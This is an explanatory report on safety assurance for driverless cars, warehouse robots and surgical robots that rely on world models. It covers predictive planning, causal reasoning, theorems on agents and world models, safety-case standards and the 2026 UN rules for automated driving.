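# Safety assurance for driverless cars, warehouse robots and surgical robots that rely on internal models of the physical world

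## How these machines act on predictions

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with no human driver. A warehouse picking robot is an arm that takes goods from stacks and shelves. A surgical robot holds instruments inside a patient's body, usually under a surgeon's direct control, though researchers are automating parts of the work. Software that chooses movements for these machines has to predict their effects, such as whether another car will brake, a stack will fall or tissue will tear. A wrong prediction can lead to an injury before a person has time to step in. Safety assurance means giving good reasons, which a regulator or customer can challenge, for believing that such a machine is acceptably safe.

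All three kinds of machine make decisions in much the same way. Software uses sensor readings to estimate the current state of the surroundings, predicts the results of possible actions, and chooses an action. The machine moves, the surroundings change, and the cycle starts again. The difficulty usually comes from a physical quantity that no sensor measures directly.

### A robotaxi turns left across traffic

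At a junction with no green arrow, a car turning left has to cross the path of oncoming vehicles. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 things an automated vehicle must be able to do and puts this turn in the group with the greatest safety demands, where the vehicle has to get steering and speed right at the same time.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, uses lidar to measure three-dimensional shape with laser beams, cameras to read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar to track speed through rain and fog (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo, 2026). The newest vehicles also carry microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that fuses the sensor streams into objects and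 their attributes, and another that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate layer of software checks the path before the car follows it.

A car's sensors cannot measure whether an oncoming driver intends to give way, so a conventional planner forecasts the other cars' paths, treats the forecast as fixed and looks for a gap. In dense traffic it may never find one, and the car stays stuck at the junction. Engineers call this the frozen robot problem. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose forecast depends on what the car itself does. The planner randomly varies its current plan to get many candidate sequences of control commands. For each candidate, a learned traffic model generates several possible responses from the surrounding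 cars, step by step, and the planner scores the results for collision risk and progress, with lower scores being better. It then blends the candidates, weighting each in proportion to exp(−(S − ρ)/β), where S is the candidate's score, ρ is the lowest score in the batch and β sets how strongly the best plans dominate. The car carries out only the first command of the blended plan before the planner repeats the whole calculation.

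Edging forward can be the best option under this scheme, because the other driver's reaction shows whether the car can make the turn. Mustafa and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where it was safer and more efficient than the alternatives. They also warn that a planner that accounts for others' reactions can make the car drive too boldly, because it relies on them to brake.

### A warehouse arm pulls a box from a mixed stack

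Pathak and Muthusamy (2025), in *Collapse and Collision Aware Grasping for Cluttered Shelf Picking*, used an arm with a suction gripper for this task. A camera takes one picture that records distance as well as colour. Software outlines each box, estimates its position and tilt, and rebuilds the stack in a physics simulator. The picture shows only the front of each box, so the software must assume how deep each box is, which affects which other boxes rest on it. It therefore runs the simulation ten times with different random depths.

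The system simulates pulling the target box forward and registers a collapse if another box suddenly speeds up. After a collapse, it resets the simulated stack, tries removing a box that fell, and works backwards until it finds an order in which nothing collapses. The real arm moves only after the system has found that order. A follow-on system, described in *A Multi-Modal Interaction Framework for Efficient Human-Robot Collaborative Shelf Picking* (2025), stores the result as a graph that links two boxes if removing one would bring down the other.

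The simulation-based planner succeeded on an untidy stack where a simple top-down rule failed. That result comes from eight physical runs, one for each combination of method, task and type of stack. A larger comparison used 2,500 photographs but scored the plans in simulation, so it does not test whether the simulator predicts real stacks correctly. The simulator also gives every box the same density, 1 kilogram per cubic metre, so a simulated carton of 23 by 31 by 25 centimetres weighs about 18 grams. The uniform density matters more than the low weight, because in a real warehouse a case of bottled water may be sitting on a box of crisps.

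### A surgical robot retracts tissue before a cut

Surgeons pull tissue aside before cutting, which stretches it and opens the layer they want to cut along. In *Beyond Instrument Motion*, Haralović, Miao and colleagues (2026) define tissue tension as the visible mechanical state that this pulling produces. Too little tension hides the layer, while too much can tear tissue or cause bleeding. They graded 3,867 clips, each about a second long, from seven robot-assisted rectal cancer operations. Excessive tension appeared in 76 clips, or 2%, so recordings of competent surgery contain few examples of the state a robot most needs to avoid.

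Those grades are based on how the tissue looks, which leaves out a good deal. *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2025) compared two automated retraction systems, one of which received force readings as well as video and the robot's motion data. That system pulled on the tissue with 62% less force on average than the other.

In *Bayesian Retraction Optimization for Tissue Attachment Mapping in Surgical Dissection*, Ho, Thach and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that pulls on tissue to find where it is attached. The robot lifts the tissue and a depth camera records its shape. Twenty neural networks then classify points beneath it as attached, free or hidden, and a statistical map combines their outputs into a probability of attachment at each point. The software picks the next pull to reveal the most informative point while lifting as little attached tissue as it can. Where the probability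 is high enough, it marks a place to cut. In four trials on chicken breast glued to a flat surface, the system found all the attachments, with some false alarms, and needed only one pull in three of the trials. The networks were noisier on real tissue than in simulation, so the researchers lowered the probability needed for a cut from 0.9 to 0.83, which is defensible in a test on chicken but would be hard to defend in a patient.

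*Deformable State Estimation for Autonomous Surgical Tissue Retraction Under Partial Observability* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) describes software that models how tissue deforms when pulled. The software reconstructs a sheet of 900 points from noisy readings of 40 of them, compares 200 candidate pulls, and chooses the one it predicts will expose the most of the target. So far the sheet is a two-dimensional simulation.

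### What a world model is

The component that predicts how the surroundings will change is a world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, build their definition on the expression

p(next state | state, action)

which stands for the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and a candidate action. In the left turn, the state includes the position and speed of every vehicle and the action is a steering and acceleration command. Applying the model repeatedly, with each predicted state as the input to the next step, gives a rollout: a predicted sequence of future states. Small errors can accumulate along it. The true state is also partly hidden, so in practice the model works from an estimate that the software builds out of past observations and actions.

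The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds no consensus on what a world model is or should predict in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). For safety, the important feature is that a world model's prediction depends on the action the machine might take. A policy is the part of the machine that turns observations into actions, and it is distinct from the world model even where one neural network does both jobs.

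The model has to treat an action as something the machine imposes, and training on recorded data does not guarantee this. If human drivers in the recordings mostly turned left after an oncoming car had begun to slow, the model may associate turning with slowing and predict that the oncoming car will slow if the robotaxi turns. A causal model avoids this mistake because it predicts what would happen if something were deliberately changed, as well as what tends to occur together.

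World models come in several forms, and they differ in how much an outsider can check.

- **Hand-written physics**, as in the box-picking simulator, puts its assumptions about mass and friction in plain view.
- **Trajectory forecasters** learn from recorded traffic to predict the paths of individual objects. They depend on the perception software having found the object.
- **Latent models** compress observations into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. They are fast, but it is difficult to tell whether a hazard survived the compression.
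- **Video generators** produce pictures of the future that anyone can watch, though a convincing picture can still contain wrong physics. The simulator that Waymo (2026) calls the Waymo World Model generates camera and lidar images in this way.
- **End-to-end policies** go from sensor data to steering commands in one network, so any world model inside is implicit.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end driving systems. A Waymo vice-president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a narrower gap between Waymo and Tesla. A system built without an explicit predictive model may still contain one, since there are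 proofs that a sufficiently capable agent must do so under certain conditions, but an assessor has less to inspect when the model is not explicit.

### Three uses, and the assurance each needs

*Planning at run time.* All three machines above can use a model while they work, as can the truck-loading software of the robotics company Dexterity. *Introducing Foresight* (Chavez), the company's own account, says the software simulates each candidate placement before a box moves and decides in under 400 milliseconds on average. Because a planner searches for the best predicted outcome, it tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chosen actions will turn out as predicted. The maker has to show that the model is accurate for the actions the planner tends to choose, and that the planner decides in time.

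A policy can be trained on rollouts imagined by a model that may never go into the vehicle. kashyap7x's *World Modeling for Physical AI* describes a driving system called World Engine that reconstructs recorded scenes, adds rare events such as cut-ins and near-misses, and uses them to refine a policy that had already learned from human driving. The refined policy drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without manual intervention. The policy can retain the model's biases after training, so the evidence has to concern how the policy behaves in the physical world. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* notes that a simulation may simplify friction, visibility, sensor noise and human movement, among other things. The resulting difference between simulated and physical behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap.

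Errors made while testing a policy inside the model don't move a machine, but they can make a dangerous machine look safe. Makers need a credibility assessment, a procedure for showing that the simulator is accurate enough for the claim its results are meant to support. A plain replay of recorded traffic is inadequate for the left turn, because the oncoming car does the same thing whatever the robotaxi does.

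It also matters whether the checks on a driving system are independent of it. Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the automatic critic that grades the driving from one underlying model. If that model is wrong about how cyclists behave, the driver may make a mistake, the simulator may show it turning out well, and the critic may fail to flag it. Wang and colleagues identify such shared failures as a risk of integrated systems. Waymo also has other checks, including its on-board validation layer, and holds that no amount of simulation can replace driverless miles.

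### The vocabulary of assurance

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions it is meant to work in, such as roads, weather and speeds. For a surgical robot, the conditions would include the procedures it is meant to perform. Shinde and colleagues point out that an ODD describes where a system may operate but doesn't specify what it must be able to do there.

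A machine can still meet a novel situation within its ODD, meaning one that differs from the training and test data in a way that affects the outcome. This can happen on an ordinary street in good weather. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lanes beside it are clear. A model's predictions in such a situation carry epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned rather than from randomness in the world. More data can reduce this uncertainty. Software can also estimate it, commonly by measuring how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ, but these estimates can become less reliable when conditions change.

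Older safety engineering concentrates on faults, such as a broken sensor or a failed chip, and ISO 26262 covers those for road vehicles. But a robotaxi can also be dangerous when every part works, for example if it turns because its model wrongly predicted that another driver would yield. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system's limits when nothing in it has broken. Most of the dangers of a wrong world model fall under SOTIF.

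A manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for autonomous products. The argument often relies on a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks proposed actions or operating conditions and can override the machine. The monitor's usefulness depends on what it can observe. In an example from Stanford Law School, a pallet blocks the one camera view that a monitor and a planner share, so the monitor may simply confirm the planner's error.

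When a machine cannot continue, it should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. But stopping can be dangerous in some situations. A car halted halfway through a left turn is in the path of traffic, and a surgical robot that freezes may be holding tissue under tension.

### Two scales of autonomy

A level of autonomy indicates how much of a task the machine does without a person. The usual scale for driving is SAE J3016, from the engineering society SAE International. Many researchers use a different scale for surgery, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in *Science Robotics* in 2017. Both scales run from 0 to 5, so they are easy to confuse.

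| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the car may warn or briefly intervene | The surgeon controls every movement |
| 1 | The car assists with steering or speed | The robot guides or steadies the surgeon's movements |
| 2 | The car handles steering and speed; the human watches throughout | The robot performs a specific task that the surgeon starts and supervises |
| 3 | The system drives within its ODD; a human must take over on request | The robot proposes a plan; the surgeon selects or approves it |
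| 4 | The system drives within its ODD and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a human could | The robot performs a whole operation with no human |

The driving scale depends largely on who must watch the road and take over, while the surgical scale depends more on who decides what the robot should do. A robotaxi with no human driver is at level 4, and nobody on board is expected to correct a bad left turn, whereas a surgical robot at level 4 would still have a doctor supervising. Automated retraction that a surgeon starts would be level 2 on the surgical scale. Even then, the surgeon can intervene in time only if there is some visible warning before the tissue tears.

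## Theory: does safe action require a model of cause and effect?

Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If v is its speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres before the brakes act and another 16 while braking, for a total of 23 metres. At 40 km/h, the total is about 16 metres. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, the car stops about 4 metres short at 40 km/h but hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h if it was travelling at 50. Sharper cameras would not help, because the van hides the pedestrian. On these assumptions, the car can stop in time only if it is already travelling at 46 km/h or less when the pedestrian steps out.

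This doesn't prove that the car needs a world model, because a rule such as "slow to 40 beside parked vans" would work just as well. The car would not have to predict anything, since the engineer who wrote the rule had already foreseen the danger. Theorists have asked whether such rules are enough, or whether a machine that handles enough different situations must contain a model of what its actions cause. Results published since 2024 give a qualified yes to the need for a model, but they are much less help in deciding whether the model is accurate enough to be safe.

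### Observing a pull and making one

As in the left turn example, a model of surgery can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of actions. *The development of tissue handling skills is sufficient and comparable after training* cites animal experiments in which damage occurred at a grasping force of 20 newtons in intestine but 1 newton in liver. An expert therefore pulls hard mainly on tissue that can withstand the force.

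The table uses invented numbers for 2,000 recorded pulls, half on tough tissue and half on fragile tissue.

| | Tears in tough tissue | Tears in fragile tissue | Tears in all recordings | Tears if the robot pulled this way every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pull | 19 of 950 (2%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) | 21% |
| Gentle pull | 0 of 50 (0%) | 57 of 950 (6%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) | 3% |

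A model that receives the force and the outcome, but not the toughness of the tissue, will learn that hard pulls are safer. A planner that relied on it would pull hard on everything and tear one piece in five. The 3.9% figure correctly predicts how often tissue tears when a surgeon pulls hard. It is wrong only when the robot chooses the force, because the robot's choice doesn't reflect the surgeon's judgement about the tissue.

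The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(tear | hard) is the probability of a tear among the hard pulls that someone observed, while P(tear | do(hard)) is the probability if someone imposes a hard pull whatever the tissue. Where the recordings include the tissue type z, a weighted sum converts one into the other and gives the last column of the table:

P(tear | do(hard)) = Σ P(tear | hard, z) P(z)

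When a hidden factor influences both a robot's action and its result, recordings give a biased estimate of the action's effect, and more recordings of the same sort won't help. Cannizzaro (2025), in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, analyses this problem for robots in general. If a planner searches through simulated futures, this bias affects the value it assigns to every option. Cannizzaro's planner simulates interventions inside a causal model, which removes the bias if the model has the right causal structure. Cannizzaro assumes that engineers know that structure, and tests the planner on a toy navigation problem.

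Random experiments would also separate the two probabilities, but nobody can let a robot pull at random on a patient. Real recordings may contain fewer hard pulls on fragile tissue than the invented ones, as the rectal cancer clips suggest. In training exercises on a surgical robot, experts used less force than novices in almost all trials, according to *Force-based assessment of tissue handling skills in simulation training for robot-assisted surgery*.

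### A theorem about changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which copes with enough changes to its surroundings must have learned a causal model of those surroundings. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. In their set-up, it observes some facts, makes a single decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The theorem covers changes that fix a variable at some value, shift it or make it noisier, as well as random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but is not retrained. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one.

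If regret is zero under every such change, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. This holds for almost all tasks, and the exceptions are finely tuned. If regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it can miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

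The proof turns on the point at which the agent's decision flips. Take a change σ whose effect is unknown, such as forcing one variable to zero, and a reference change τ that fixes every variable. The scoring rule is known, so the advantage of decision 0 over decision 1 under τ is known too. Suppose the agent prefers decision 0 under σ and decision 1 under τ. Now apply σ with probability q and τ otherwise. As q rises, an optimal agent switches at some value q*, where the two decisions are equally good:

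q*Δ(σ) + (1 − q*)Δ(τ) = 0

Here Δ is the expected advantage of decision 0. The only unknown is Δ(σ), and its value shows how the forced variable affects the others. Repeating the procedure with other changes recovers the whole graph.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt also present the result as a sharper version of a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often take to mean that any good controller must model the system it controls. The 1970 theorem proves much less than that, and a trivial controller can satisfy it.

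The 2024 result is awkward to apply to robotics, though, because it covers only decisions that do not alter the part of the world that determines the score. That includes judging a patient's risk, but not pulling on tissue or driving. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that most control tasks fall outside the theorem and expect it to extend to them. For now, it applies more naturally to a robotaxi's classification of a shape as a pedestrian than to its decision to brake. It also assumes that the system performs competently under local changes to every relevant variable, which no maker could test.

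### A theorem about many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that do change their surroundings. They assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities stay fixed. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. They also assume that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, so δ is the largest fraction by which it can fall short.

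From such an agent's choices alone, an outsider can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate P̂ obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a bet. For example, a warehouse robot might have to pull and restore a stack 100 times, where the stack collapses in 10% of pulls. The robot succeeds if it signals "left" at the start and the stack then collapses at most k times, or if it signals "right" and the stack collapses more than k times. When k is small, "right" is the better choice. As k rises, a capable robot switches to "left" near k = 10, the expected number of collapses. An assessor can therefore estimate the probability of collapse by dividing the value of k at the switch by 100, without inspecting the robot's software.

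Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle.

Two papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average across a set of tests. It proves that when part of the world is hidden, the agent also needs a memory that distinguishes between histories leading to clearly different predictions.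 This applies to the parked van, because the pavement looks the same whether or not a pedestrian walked behind the van three seconds ago.

### Having a model and having a good enough one

None of this makes the model accurate enough for safety. Suppose the stack collapses once in 10,000 pulls and the robot's δ is 0.1. The 100-pull goal has a depth of 201, because each pull counts as two sub-goals and the opening signal as one. The formula then allows an error of about 0.001 in the estimated probability of collapse, ten times the probability itself. A robot could therefore meet every condition of the theorem even if its choices were consistent with a stack that never falls. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the robot would have to be competent at goals involving about 1.1 million pulls in a row. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an imperfect agent need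 not have learned low-probability transitions. For comparison, Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate required of safety-critical systems at around one in 100 million hours of operation.

The theorem also does not show that the agent plans with its model, only that the information is present in its choices. And as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent learns distinctions that its goals never test. If the robot is never tested with a case of bottled water resting on a box of crisps, good results do not show how it would handle that arrangement.

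The two Richens theorems together imply that an agent can achieve any goal in one fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other, but may need to know this to cope with a changed environment. Suppose dented cartons and leaning stacks usually appear together in a warehouse. While conditions stay the same, a robot working there doesn't need to know which causes which. But if a new supplier's cartons arrive already dented, the robot needs to know whether dents make stacks lean or leaning stacks dent the cartons. Success at many tasks at one site is therefore weak evidence that a robot will succeed at another.

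Accident investigators also need to answer counterfactual questions about individual cases, such as whether a particular pedestrian would have escaped injury if the car had been travelling at 40 km/h. Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of interventions does not, in general, settle such questions. Answering them also requires assumptions about which chance factors would have stayed the same.

### Is likelihood the wrong target?

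Developers commonly train a predictive model to give high probability to whatever happened in its data. Rare events contribute little to that objective, so a model can neglect them and still score well. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong priority for machines that can hurt people and describes three mismatches between prediction and safe action.

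One distinction is between likelihood and risk. Suppose a pedestrian emerges from behind the van one time in a thousand. A model that always predicts a clear road is right 99.9% of the time, but the car should choose its speed with the remaining case in mind, especially as slowing from 50 to 40 km/h over 50 metres adds less than a second. If a well-calibrated model gave the pedestrian a probability of 0.001, the planner could weigh that against the harm. Ma and colleagues answer that the model may have lost the possibility altogether. If its compressed description of the scene omits the fact that the van blocks the view, no later calculation of risk can restore it. This is a good argument for adding something to likelihood, but a weak one for abandoning it. The training objective they suggest keeps prediction error as one term and adds others for value, risk and the room left to recover.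 They also warn that showing a model extra rare events distorts its probabilities, which then need correcting.

The mismatch between prediction and intervention is the same problem as with tissue, except that other people also react, as they do at the left turn. Recordings contain outcomes only for the actions that drivers took. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) similarly argues that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions, while a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility changes the risk. Zou plans to address this with structural causal world models, intended as an assurance tool.

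The remaining mismatch that Ma and colleagues identify concerns time. A car passing the van at 50 km/h has hit nothing by the time it is too late to brake for the pedestrian. Their own examples are an assertive merge that sets off a chain of braking further back, and repeated cautious waiting that ends in deadlock. They want the machine to predict further ahead and to keep records of near misses, including what it did, what followed and which assumption failed. They accept that these records go out of date when the sensors or traffic rules change.

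Ma and colleagues call a model of this kind a risk-informed world model. To decide whether it must represent a particular future, they propose removing that future and checking whether the choice of action changes. Without the hidden pedestrian, 50 km/h looks better than 40 km/h, so the model must represent that future. The test can't find a hazard that no person or machine has included. Ma and colleagues report no experiments, and it is not yet known whether a model trained this way would drive more safely.

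### The case for doing without an explicit model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting does not need to store a description of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of agents built without explicit models has largely supported his view, although evidence is growing that such agents learn implicit ones. They also proved that an agent needs no world model, even to act optimally, if it pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely each outcome is.

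The theorems apply to machines that handle many goals over many steps. A robotaxi that drives slowly around a few suburbs has much the same goal on every trip, and the theorems don't rule out a reactive or end-to-end policy doing this safely within its ODD. The two camps may also disagree less than they appear to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model, and that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

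An explicit model still gives an assessor more to inspect. The 2025 theorem offers a way to extract a model from a policy, but the policy must accept the proof's elaborate bets as input, and a network built to drive passengers to an address would not.

The argument from a narrow ODD also has a weakness, because novel situations can arise inside the ODD. A policy without a good causal model can be safe if the ODD excludes the changes that would make it fail. The maker should have to provide evidence that those changes don't occur on the streets where the car will drive.

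### Can video teach physics?

Video is a plentiful source of training data for machines that need a model. Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, doubts that image analysis alone can yield reliable models of how objects move and interact. Predicting the result of an action also requires knowledge of physical properties and causal relations, and a plausible picture of the future may not be precise enough for a safe decision. Sifakis considers prediction necessary but not sufficient for autonomous machines, because it doesn't determine which outcomes are acceptable.

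Elementary mechanics supports part of this. A box sliding to a halt on a level floor slows at a rate μg, whatever its mass, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. A full carton and an empty one with the same coefficient of friction, released at the same speed, therefore move identically on film. Pushing each with a known force F makes the difference in mass detectable, because the acceleration becomes F/m − μg, which depends on the mass m.

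Software can recover such properties when it has the right information. Kandukuri, Achterhold and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Identify Physical Parameters from Video Using Differentiable Physics*, trained a network that identified mass and friction in simulated scenes of objects being pushed, sliding and colliding. But the network received the sequence of actions along with the video and had a built-in physics engine. The result shows that cameras can contribute a great deal to a physical model, but it does little to answer Sifakis's doubt about images alone.

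*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) notes that newer and much larger video models predict well yet fail tests of physical reasoning. *WoW* (2025) attributes this to learning from passive observation. It describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on 2 million recordings of robots handling objects. The model did well on the researchers' own test of physical consistency but still produced what they call physical hallucinations. The researchers had other AI models criticise each video and rewrite the instructions for the next attempt, to bring the videos closer to real physics.

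## What regulators require of driverless road vehicles

The main regulators of driverless cars judge how a car behaves and how its maker manages risk, and do not require the car to contain a world model. The maker may use a predictive planner, an end-to-end network or a fixed rule such as "slow to 40 beside parked vans". The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that new United Nations rules do not mandate a technology or set numerical limits on performance. Regulators examine a world model only where the maker's safety case depends on it, for instance because the model produced the test results.

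### Known and unknown dangers

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which identifies the ways a car could injure someone. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, they rate each dangerous event by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and whether someone could still avoid the harm. In an ordinary car that person is usually the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver.

Under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), engineers look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that expose them. In a hypothetical example, a detector misses pedestrians when the sun is low behind them. The standard classifies situations by whether the car handles them safely and whether that is known.

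| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car slows beside a parked van, and tests confirm that it can stop in time | Tests show that the car passes the van too fast on a wet road |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested the car beside a tall hedge, but it would slow down there too | A van has mirrored sides, and the car mistakes the reflection for open road |

The mirrored van is a slightly imperfect example, because a danger is no longer unknown once someone writes it down. When engineers know about a danger, they can improve the software or exclude the situation from the ODD, for example by keeping the car off the road in heavy rain. They search for unknown dangers by driving, running simulations and asking experts what could go wrong. They cannot show that they have found them all, so the maker has to argue that any that remain are rare enough to accept.

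UL 4600, the safety-case standard first published in 2020, lists many hazards and common oversights, and the maker must deal with each or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard does not include a driving test, but it calls for an assessor independent of the designers and for measurements after launch that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles. It applies the principles of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained software, where an error may come from the data rather than the code. For a network that detects pedestrians, the maker would specify what the network must detect, show that the training and test data contain enough people stepping out from behind vehicles, and analyse the remaining errors. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than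 a full international standard.

### A safety case for the parked van

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts people can trust, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

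"The vehicle copes with a pedestrian hidden by a parked van" is too vague to be a claim, because coping could mean stopping, slowing down or hitting the pedestrian gently. A maker could replace it with this:

*On 50 km/h streets in its ODD, the car passes a parked van slowly enough to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.*

With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the earlier stopping-distance calculation gives a top speed of 46 km/h. The claim then follows from four smaller claims.

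| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises that the van blocks its view | Results on recordings of streets with parked vehicles | A kind of van that the recordings lack |
| The car keeps to 46 km/h or less beside the van | Logs from simulation and public roads | A software update that changes the planner |
| The brakes act within half a second of the pedestrian appearing | Track tests with adult and child dummies | Dark clothing at dusk |
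| The car brakes at 6 metres per second squared | Brake tests with worn tyres | A wet road |

If a wet road cuts braking to 4 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed falls to 39 km/h. The maker must then program the car to slow down further in the wet or exclude wet roads from the ODD.

Suppose the maker stages the whole encounter 300 times on a track and the car stops every time. If the car failed in a fraction p of such encounters, the chance of 300 successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The result supports a failure rate below roughly 1 in 100, but only for encounters like those on the track. A large fleet needs a much lower failure rate, so the maker also needs strong evidence for each of the smaller claims.

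A bigger problem with the claim is that pedestrians don't always step out 20 metres ahead. If one steps out 8 metres ahead, a car doing 46 km/h covers more than 6 metres before the brakes act and hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h. To stop in 8 metres, it would have to pass every van at 26 km/h. Brake tests can't settle which distance the maker should use, because that depends on how people behave on those streets and how much risk the public will accept.

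### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted a global framework for automated driving systems. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three countries abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

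The maker needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, from development to use on the road. Auditors check these procedures, so the authority assesses the company as well as the car. An audit can show, for example, that engineers have a process for reviewing near misses, but not that they drew the right conclusions from them.

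The maker has to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions that require tests to give "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the edges of the car's operational design domain. The tests must include normal driving, emergencies and system faults. The maker also has to explain how it measures coverage and what target it set. Foretellix interprets the rules to mean that an authority can reject a safety case with too little coverage, but it sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a demanding interpretation.

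A coverage target prevents a maker from relying on easy miles on empty roads. But a maker can calculate coverage only for conditions that someone has listed, so a car could reach 100% coverage without encountering the mirrored van. The rules partly address this by requiring makers to draw scenarios from recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation.

The maker tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and must show that its test methods, including any simulator, are credible. Assessors look at the combined coverage, so one kind of test can fill gaps left by another. The authority may also ask for demonstrations or further tests. To test for a pedestrian hidden by a parked van, a maker might vary the pedestrian's speed and position in simulation, check the most dangerous combinations with a dummy on a track, and use public roads to find out how often vans block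 the view.

**In-service reporting.** After launch, the maker has to monitor its vehicles and report serious events to the authority. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls this a regulatory feedback loop. Researchers are also looking for warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. In work that the European Commission presented in October 2026, researchers tested simple measures of danger on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It would be less useful in the case of the parked van, where the car may have no vehicle ahead of it before the pedestrian appears.

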